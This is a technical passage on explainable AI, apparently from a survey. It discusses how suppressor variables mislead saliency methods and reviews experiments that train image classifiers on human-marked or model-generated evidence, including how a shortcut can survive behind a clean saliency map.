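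where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal value falls below t. The rule beats x1 alone only while r is above 0.5. With the brain recordings, moving the second sensor could weaken the correlation. A developer should therefore check that the sensors still pick up the same noise, while someone worried about a shortcut would check whether the feature still accompanies the label.

To tell a suppressor from a feature that predicts the label, an analyst can train a new model on the suspect feature alone, as in the hypothesis-only tests of sentence pairs. A score well above chance means the feature predicts the label. A chance-level score could mean the feature is a suppressor, or that it determines the label only together with another feature, like the code words planted in the sentence pairs.

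A real feature can both help predict the label and help the model remove noise. *Role of Suppressor Variables in Primary Prevention Obesity Research* distinguishes classical suppression, where the variable has little or no correlation with the outcome, from negative suppression, where the variable is correlated with the outcome but its weight in the model has the opposite sign. A model trained only on a negative suppressor could therefore beat chance, even though the full model uses that feature partly to remove noise.

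### Pictures with a known noise pattern

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, tested saliency methods on artificial pictures that contain a suppressor. They built each 8-by-8-pixel picture from three layers:

picture = λ₁ × y × signal pattern + λ₂ × ρ × distractor pattern + λ₃ × background noise

Here y is the class, +1 or −1, and ρ is a random number unrelated to y. The λs set the strength of each layer. The signal pattern has patches in the upper left and lower left corners, and the distractor pattern has patches in the upper left and upper right. The upper left corner therefore resembles x1, and the upper right resembles x2.

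"Distractor" here means a noise pattern laid over the picture, not a type of wrong prediction as in Boggust and colleagues' list.

The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 pictures at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. At the highest strength, the classifiers were almost always right. Nothing in the right half of the pictures was related to the class, so the researchers counted any importance there as a false positive.

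In the maps averaged over many pictures, the plain gradient, LIME, SHAP, Anchors and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) all marked the upper right corner. So did permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values between examples and measures how much the model's performance drops. LRP and permutation importance gave this corner much more weight than the lower left, which contained signal without the distractor. For single pictures, the paper's text and a figure caption contradict each other on whether SHAP marked the right half.

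In the case solved by hand, permutation importance has to mark x2 as important, because shuffling x2 replaces it with unrelated noise and lowers the accuracy from 100% to 76% (last row of the table).

Five methods left the right half largely unmarked: Pattern, PatternNet, PatternAttribution, FIRM and the plain correlation between each pixel and the model's output. Pattern, the simplest of the group apart from correlation, uses the covariance between each feature and the output. In the hand-solved case the output equals z, so the scores are

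Cov(x1, z) = 1

Cov(x2, z) = 0

Some brain-imaging researchers now convert their models' weights this way before interpreting them, as in *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*.

The experiment clearly shows that popular methods mark suppressors. It is weaker evidence that Pattern explains models better, because the researchers defined the right answer as the pixels related to the class, and Pattern uses covariance, which measures that relation almost directly. Wilming, Budding and colleagues also observe that PatternNet and PatternAttribution's maps for a single picture closely matched their maps for the whole dataset and barely resembled the picture.

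Suppose a second model's output is just x1. The covariance of x1 with that output is 2, and the covariance of x2 with it is 1, because x1 and x2 both contain d. Pattern therefore gives x2 a nonzero score for a model that ignores it, even though it gave x2 a score of zero for the model that needs it. The scores correctly show that the second model's output still contains the noise, but an analyst who read them as a list of the features each model used would be wrong about both models.

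### Should an explanation mark x2?

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. They call this the statistical association property, and they base their argument on how people use explanations. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and blood pressure normally rises with age. A model may use age to correct the blood pressure reading. A researcher who saw age highlighted might conclude that the disease depends on age, and a doctor who knew that it doesn't might reject a sound model.

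The same applies to a hiring model that gives weight to an applicant's sex. The model may be favouring one sex, or it may be correcting another feature for a difference between the sexes that has nothing to do with job performance. Highlighting sex as an important feature doesn't show which of these the model is doing.

A doctor who considers a patient's age when interpreting a blood pressure reading also uses the suppressor, age. If G recorded the doctor's evidence, it would include age, and the prediction would be human aligned.

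The opposing view is that an explanation of a model should identify every feature the model uses. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) applies this view to applicants who want to know why a model made its prediction about them, and reserves explanations that are "true to the data" for scientific discovery. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) adds debugging as a reason to find out which of two correlated features, such as weight and body mass index, a model depends on.

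Both papers are about Shapley values, the basis of SHAP. When only some features are known, the marginal version fills in the rest without regard to the known ones, while the conditional version uses values that usually accompany them.

For an input with z = +1 and d = −1.5, x1 is −0.5 and x2 is −1.5, and the model correctly outputs +1. The marginal scores are −0.5 for x1 and +1.5 for x2. The conditional scores are about 0.27 and 0.73. Both versions give x2 the larger score, which is reasonable for this input because x1 alone would have led to the wrong answer, and an explanation without x2 couldn't account for the prediction.

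The example also shows that using the data's correlations isn't enough to satisfy Haufe and his co-authors' criterion. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, proved this for a more general two-feature problem. If the noises in the two features have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the best linear rule weights x2 in proportion to −c × s₁/s₂. Gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients and both kinds of Shapley value give x2 some importance unless c is 0. Pattern and FIRM always give it none when applied to the best rule.

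A strict association rule also has a counterexample. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) consider a label that is the product of two features, each +1 or −1 with equal chance. As with the code words, only the two features together reveal the label, so checking them one at a time would mark neither. Martin and Haufe therefore accept that a full explanation has to consider features together.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans make it seem. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues had already distinguished a surgeon, who must know where in the brain a function is located, from someone building a brain-computer interface, who mainly needs accurate predictions. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues also grant that a developer may want a list of every feature a model uses. Wilming, Budding and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of list, for example by keeping only the features that appear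 on both. Keeping only those features would protect a researcher looking for causes of a disease, but it would hide x2 from the engineer who maintains the second sensor. Showing the lists side by side would serve both the researcher and the engineer.

### Changing the breakfast or the record

It isn't always clear what "using" a feature means. In another example from Martin and Haufe, a doctor tests for diabetes by measuring the blood glucose of a patient who has eaten breakfast. In their simplified model, diabetes adds 40 units to the reading and each gram of carbohydrate adds 0.4, so a good predictor subtracts 0.4 units for each gram recorded.

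If the patient eats 50 grams more, the reading and the correction both rise by 20 units, and the prediction stays the same. If someone adds 50 grams to the record but the patient eats no more, the correction subtracts 20 units too many, which is half the effect of diabetes. The prediction therefore changes with an error in the record but not with the size of the breakfast. Most tests of saliency methods change one feature at a time, which corresponds to changing the record but not the breakfast.

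In Martin and Haufe's results, ordinary Shapley values made a large breakfast look like evidence against diabetes. This is correct for a fixed glucose reading, since the breakfast already explains part of it, but it could easily mislead someone into thinking that carbohydrates protect against the disease. Their alternative changes how the calculation treats the other features. For a label Y, a feature X and a set K of other features, the two versions of X's contribution are

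ordinary: E[Y | X, K] − E[Y | K]

causal: E[Y | X, do(K)] − E[Y | do(K)]

E is the expected value, and do(K) means someone sets the features in K instead of observing them. If an experimenter sets the glucose level, it is no longer evidence about diabetes or breakfast, so the carbohydrate score becomes zero.

This removes the misleading score, but the analyst has to know which variables cause which, and generally can't learn that from data alone. The scores also describe how the label relates to the features, so the analyst can't tell from them whether a particular trained network would fail if the food record were wrong.

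*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) starts from the same subtraction of two features and addresses how to keep suppressors out of explanations of more complex models. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues report that extensions of Pattern to such models have done better in tests on non-linear data, though these extensions satisfy the association property only under certain conditions.

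### Do suppressors explain highlighted watermarks?

A translucent watermark on a photograph could be a suppressor. If it covers part of a dog and part of the background, a network could use the background part to work out how the watermark has changed the dog's appearance. *Feature salience* tested whether this explains why saliency maps highlight watermarks. The researchers trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three sets of photographs. The watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first set, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third.

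If suppression were the main cause, the watermark should have been more important in networks from the second set than in networks from the third, which were trained without watermarks. All five saliency methods showed the opposite. Suppression is therefore a poor explanation for most of the highlighting in this experiment, even though the mathematics shows that it can cause highlighting.

Among networks from the first two sets, the watermark's presence in the test picture explained 61% to 70% of the variation in its importance. Whether it had predicted the label in training explained only 2% to 3%. Accuracy distinguished the two sets much better than importance did. When the researchers tested the networks on pictures where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, the AUC of networks from the first set fell from 92% to 79%. Networks from the second set scored 89% on both kinds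 of test picture.

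## Training models to use the evidence people mark

A developer who thinks a classifier relies on a watermark can test this by retraining the model to ignore it. If the developer is right and the retraining works, accuracy should rise on pictures where the watermark no longer predicts the label. If the saliency method highlighted the watermark even though the model didn't rely on it, retraining might improve the saliency map without changing the model's answers.

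### A penalty on gradients outside the evidence

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty to the usual training loss, the number that training tries to make small. For one picture, the loss is

loss = −Σₖ yₖ log pₖ + λ₁ Σ_d (A_d × ∂/∂x_d Σₖ log pₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, where pₖ is the model's probability for category k, and yₖ is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others. The middle term, which is new, penalizes the model for each irrelevant pixel to which its log probabilities are sensitive. A_d is 1 if people marked pixel d as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The last term is a standard penalty on large weights θ.

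Ross and colleagues usually set λ₁, the weight on the penalty, to 1,000. A single irrelevant pixel with a gradient of 0.01 then adds 1,000 × 0.01² = 0.1 to the loss, about as much as a correct answer given with 90% confidence. They penalized large gradients on irrelevant pixels but did not reward them on relevant ones, because gradients can rightly be small even on good evidence and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

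Their main test used handwritten digits with a grey 4-by-4-pixel patch in a randomly chosen corner. In training, the shade of the patch depended on the digit (255 − 25 × digit), while in the test pictures it was random. A small network scored 99.6% in training but 55% on the test. Applying the penalty to the patches changed the network's behaviour, raising its test accuracy to the 96% that the same network reached on ordinary digits.

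People may not need to mark every picture. When either of two rules could classify a set of tiny artificial pictures, the network always learned the rule about the corner pixels. Penalizing the network for relying on the corners made it learn the other rule, and 50 marked pictures (0.2% of the set) were enough if every training batch included some of them.

Choosing λ₁ is harder. Developers normally pick such settings by accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same patches, the most accurate model may be one that uses them. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal.

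Another version of the method uses no human marks. It trains one model, then trains a second that is penalized for relying on the pixels where the first model's gradients were largest. On the digits, the second model matched the ordinary baseline, but later models began relying on the patches again. A person still has to decide which model uses acceptable evidence.

### Irrelevant regions gave the same gain

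Training models to use the evidence people mark also seemed to work on a more realistic task, visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. In the VQA-CPv2 dataset, the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets, so a model that has learned to answer "two" whenever a question begins "How many" will do badly on the test. Two methods, HINT and SCR, trained models to be more sensitive to the regions that people considered relevant, and raised test accuracy by 8 to 10 points.

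In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with the wrong regions. In one version, they reversed the human importance scores, so the model learned to use what people had ignored. Two other versions used random scores, and in one of these the scores changed on every pass through the data.

| Regions used in training | HINT, training | HINT, test | SCR, training | SCR, test |
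|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 84.0% | 40.1% | 84.0% | 40.1% |
| Relevant | 73.9% | 48.2% | 75.9% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 71.2% | 48.0% | 75.7% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 72.0% | 48.1% | 70.0% | 49.1% |
| Random, changing | 71.9% | 48.1% | 69.6% | 49.2% |

Using the relevant regions made practically no difference to test accuracy. Training accuracy fell in every version, which suggests that the extra loss worked by reducing the model's reliance on common training answers. To check this, Shrestha and colleagues dropped the regions and added a loss term that pushed the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. Applying it to just 1% of the training data gave a test accuracy of 48.9%.

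On VQAv2, the common answers are the same in training and testing, so forgetting them should reduce accuracy. Accuracy did fall, from 64.4% to 61.3%, when either method used the relevant regions. With irrelevant or random regions, HINT's accuracy fell a little further, to between 59.4% and 60.3%, so the human scores may have helped HINT slightly. SCR showed no consistent difference between relevant regions and the others.

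Training with the relevant regions did improve the overlap. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as properly grounded if the region that most affected it was among the three most relevant ones. HINT and SCR did better on this measure with relevant regions than with the wrong ones, but only 29.8% and 19.8% of their correct answers, respectively, were properly grounded. If an evaluation had reported the higher test accuracy alongside the better overlap, readers might have concluded that one caused the other.

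This result doesn't necessarily apply to the grey patches. Ross and colleagues didn't try penalizing the wrong pixels on those digits, but in their artificial pictures the network switched from the penalized rule to the other one. A general weakening of what it had learned would not explain that switch. Penalizing the wrong pixels is an easy control to run, but few later studies include it.

### Closer to human fixations, with the same answers

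In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) trained a vision transformer to attend to where people look. The human data came from SALICON, a set of everyday photographs that uses people's mouse activity as a substitute for their eye movements. Training adjusted only the self-attention weights, which control how the transformer combines information from different patches of the image. A control model was trained the same way, except that each photograph was paired with a different photograph's fixation map.

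The tuned model's attention maps matched human fixations better than the original model's or the control's on all five measures. The control was trained on just as many human maps, so the improvement must depend on having the right map for each photograph. The improvement was modest. On the measure of how widely attention spreads over the picture, the tuned model closed about a tenth of the gap between the original model and people.

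The overlap improved, but accuracy did not change on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on copies damaged by noise, blur or simulated weather, or on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. Knights fairly presents this as alignment without a loss of accuracy, though there was no gain either.

The training loss makes that outcome likely. It rewarded a match with human fixations, but it also penalized any change in the internal summary that the transformer uses to compute its label. The part that computes the label was frozen, so a model trained to keep its summary the same will mostly keep its answers too, including any that depend on a shortcut.

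The same approach failed on a ResNet-50. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%, and the correlation between its maps and human fixations fell from 0.39 to 0.11. Knights attributes the difference to the transformer's separate attention mechanism. But the training was supposed to raise the correlation, so the procedure may have been unsuitable for the ResNet.

### Tighter maps on chest X-rays

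Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, used boxes that radiologists drew around the signs of disease. These boxes are closer to diagnostic evidence than fixations are. They trained 224 networks on chest X-rays, one for each combination of seven diseases, eight versions of the loss and four strengths of the penalty. The penalty, 1 − SC, was the share of the most salient half of the Grad-CAM map that lay outside the boxes.

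Ordinary training produced diffuse saliency maps that overlapped most of the boxes but extended far beyond them. The penalty concentrated the maps, placing more of the total saliency inside the boxes. It lowered peak accuracy by about one percentage point in the example with training curves. Across all the diseases, median accuracy stayed roughly level as the penalty grew stronger, and mean accuracy fell slightly.

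Raising the penalty's weight from 0.25 to 1 increased the share of total saliency inside the boxes, but fewer boxes contained any salient area. SC for the most salient half of the map also fell, although the penalty is meant to raise it. This score is an awkward target anyway, because always keeping half the picture limits SC when the box is small.

The experiment showed better overlap at about the same accuracy, but all the training and test images came from one collection, VinDr-CXR, so it doesn't show whether the networks would do better at a hospital with different equipment. Steady accuracy on familiar images can't answer that question, because a network that stopped using a hospital tag would be expected to lose accuracy on its own hospital's images and gain accuracy elsewhere.

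### Guidance from another model

Two 2025 studies replaced the human marks with maps from other software and did test under changed conditions. In *Learning to Look*, Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025) gave a vision-language model the word "digit" and used the regions it highlighted to guide a small convolutional network. They compared this method with Ross and colleagues' penalty on two datasets, one with the grey patches and one with coloured digits. In the coloured dataset, each digit has its own colour in training, and the colours are reversed in the test.

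| Test accuracy | Ordinary training | Ross and colleagues' penalty | Vision-language guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey patches | 52.8% | 99.0% | 96.2% |
| Coloured digits | 0.1% | 0.1% | 64.9% |

Both methods removed most of the harm done by the patches. On the coloured digits, the older penalty didn't help, because the colour is on the digit itself, where the penalty doesn't apply.

The improvement to 64.9% is real, since the colours in the test were misleading, but its cause is less clear. For this dataset, Yang and colleagues reduced the guiding maps to a thin band around the digit's outline. For the first 11 of 30 passes through the data, they trained the network only to match the maps. The network may have learned to use outlines, or the long first stage and the heavy weight on the maps may have kept it from learning the colours as thoroughly. Training with maps from randomly chosen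 digits would help separate the two explanations, as it did for visual question answering.

The method also takes less human work, but it still requires as much human knowledge. For the grey patches, the researchers included "corner", "patch" and "corner patch" in the list of background words they gave the vision-language model, which in effect told it what the shortcut was.

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, alternated between training a classifier and a second network, the masker. The masker learns to mark the important part of each picture, meaning a region that gives the classifier high confidence in the right label when kept and low confidence when removed. The classifier then learns to make its Grad-CAM map match that region.

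They trained on each of four photograph collections and tested on the other three. Their method had the highest accuracy in 8 of the 12 combinations but did worse than ordinary training in the other 4. Compared with ordinary training, it raised accuracy from 90.0% to 96.6% when trained on LabelMe and tested on Caltech101, but lowered it from 73.4% to 65.8% when trained on SUN09 and tested on Caltech101. Average accuracy across all 12 combinations was slightly higher with their method, at 65.9% compared with 64.6% for ordinary training.

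One comparison by Hong and colleagues comes close to an irrelevant-region control. It used each pixel's brightness as the mask, which has little to do with where the object is. When the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, the brightness masks scored 86.90% on VOC2007, against 86.91% for the learned masks, but they did worse than the learned masks on the other three collections. The researchers didn't report this comparison for new collections, so it can't show how much of the gain there depended on good masks.

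Learning the masks from the classifier can reinforce the classifier's mistakes. If it already recognizes cows by the grass, keeping the grass gives high confidence and removing it gives low confidence. The masker will then mark the grass, and the next round will train the classifier to rely on it more. Human marks have faults too, but they don't depend on what the classifier has already learned.

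### Separating the masks from the attribution loss

When a method gives a model object outlines, the outlines might help without any penalty on the model's explanations. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, designed controls for this. Their method divides a photograph into 50 regions and searches for a small set that supports the label, in the same spirit as the search for sufficient input subsets. It scores a set S by

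F(S) = p(label | only S visible) + 1 − p(label | S hidden)

If the highest-ranked region lies outside the object, the training loss includes its score. For example, if the model gives "beagle" a probability of 0.6 from a patch of lawn alone and 0.7 with that patch hidden, the loss includes 0.6 + 1 − 0.7 = 0.9. A second term penalizes whatever lower-ranked regions outside the object add to the score.

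The two controls had no attribution loss and used the same outlines only to alter the training photographs. One randomly blanked the background, and the other pasted the object onto the background of another photograph.

| Test photographs and model | Ordinary training | Blanked backgrounds | Swapped backgrounds | Attribution loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-Bench, CLIP | 61.6% | 64.4% | 64.8% | 65.4% |
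| Saliency-Bench, ViT | 53.8% | 57.5% | 58.8% | 58.1% |
| Saliency-Bench, ResNet-101 | 41.2% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 55.9% |
| ImageNet-S, CLIP | 79.1% | 80.1% | 80.6% | 79.8% |
| ImageNet-S, ViT | 79.1% | 76.9% | 74.9% | 79.4% |
| ImageNet-S, ResNet-101 | 70.3% | 70.8% | 69.1% | 73.1% |

Chen and colleagues emphasize that their method has the highest average, but a control did better in three of the six rows. On Saliency-Bench, most of the gain over ordinary training appeared without the attribution loss. The last row is the best evidence for the loss itself. In the row above it, the method leads the controls mainly because altering the backgrounds made the ViT worse.

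In their comparison, an older method that matches the model's maps to the outlines increased overlap but reduced accuracy. For the ViT on ImageNet-S, it raised the pointing-game score from 87.0% to 91.3% and lowered accuracy from 79.1% to 70.8%.

These figures are for ordinary photographs. The only changed condition tested was added noise, in a single training run. The ResNet's accuracy on noisy photographs rose from 12.2% to 45.7%. CLIP's rose from 60.0% to 61.6%, but the noise lowered its accuracy by more than it had before the new training. Noise doesn't break a link between object and background, so we can't tell from either result whether the models stopped using backgrounds. Chen and colleagues say their overlap scores don't establish robustness to new kinds of data.

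They also tried the method on a model that operates a phone by looking at screenshots and choosing where to tap. Ordinary training gave 84.6% correct taps, and the new method gave 89.2%. A control that rewarded correct taps, with no attribution loss, reached 87.7%, even though its pointing-game score, which measures overlap, fell from 0.815 to 0.769. The published percentages all fit a test of 65 tasks, in which case the best and worst methods differ by three taps.

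### A model that ignores a box its map still marks

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, measured overlap and behaviour in the same models. Their artificial pictures contain one or two crosses, and the task is to tell how many. In training, a small box sits in the bottom left corner if there is one cross and in the bottom right if there are two. In the test pictures, the corners are swapped.

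An ordinary network learned to rely on the box and had an AUC of 0 on pictures with swapped corners, so it ranked every pair of pictures the wrong way round. Ross and colleagues' penalty moved the saliency away from the box and stopped the network from relying on it, but training was unstable and never reached the best performance.

In another version, the researchers scrambled all the pixels outside the crosses during training, so no box appeared in the training pictures. The network classified the test pictures well, but its saliency map still marked the box, possibly because the box's edges activate the same detectors as the crosses. If the box adds about the same amount to the score in either corner, it gets a high saliency without changing how the pictures rank. An analyst who judged this network by its map would reject a model that had never learned the shortcut.

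Viviano and colleagues then used medical images in which the disease was linked to the hospital or to the angle of the picture. Training with experts' outlines again helped when that link changed, but the models whose maps agreed best with the outlines didn't reliably do best on the new images. The researchers suggest that the cause of poor generalization may not always be in one part of the image. For instance, a difference in contrast between two hospitals' scanners affects the lung as much as the area around it.

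### How a clean map can hide a shortcut

A gradient penalty measures how the output would respond to a slight change in a pixel. A model can satisfy it and still depend on a large change. Take a model with two categories whose score depends only on a patch s, which is +1 or −1:

z = w × s

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The gradient of p with respect to s is w × p × (1 − p). When s is +1, a model with w = 1 has a p of 0.73 and a gradient of 0.20, while a model with w = 10 has a p of 0.99995 and a gradient of 0.0005. The second model depends on the patch just as completely and is far more confident, but a penalty on this gradient would be close to zero.

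Ross and colleagues avoid this problem by using log probabilities. The gradient of their sum is w × (1 − 2p), which is −0.46 for the first model and about −10 for the second, so heavier reliance on the patch brings a larger penalty. But a more flexible network can avoid this penalty too. The grey patches in their digits come in ten shades, 25 units apart. If a network's response stays flat around each shade and jumps halfway between them, its gradient is zero at every shade in the training data. The penalty is then zero and the map shows no reliance on the patch, even though the patch still determines the answer. Their network evidently did not do this, because its accuracy recovered when the shades were random.

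A network can also avoid a penalty based on Grad-CAM while still using evidence outside the marked area. Each cell of the map comes from a late layer of the network and combines information from a wide area of the picture. The network could carry information about a hospital tag into a cell over the lung, and the map would then highlight the lung.

All of these show up in the test used for planted tags, where the analyst changes only the shortcut and counts how many answers change. For the digits, the analyst repaints the patch in each test picture with the shade of another digit. The change has to be as large as the differences that occur in the data, because a slight change, like a gradient, can miss the effect of a larger one. Running the test before and after the new training shows whether the training reduced the model's dependence on the shortcut, and running it on a model trained with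 irrelevant regions in place of the human marks shows whether those marks were responsible.

If nobody knows what the shortcut is, the closest substitute is data from a source where it is unlikely to hold, such as another hospital. Many other things will differ there too, so a gain is harder to attribute to better evidence. A second saliency method is a weaker check. Chen and colleagues scored their Saliency-Bench models with two methods not used in training, and overlap rose in five of six comparisons. This makes it less likely that the models had merely adapted to one way of drawing the map. One of the two methods, RISE, builds its map by hiding random parts of the picture and recording the model's output, but the overlap score measures only whether the map falls on the object, not how often the answer changes when the background does.
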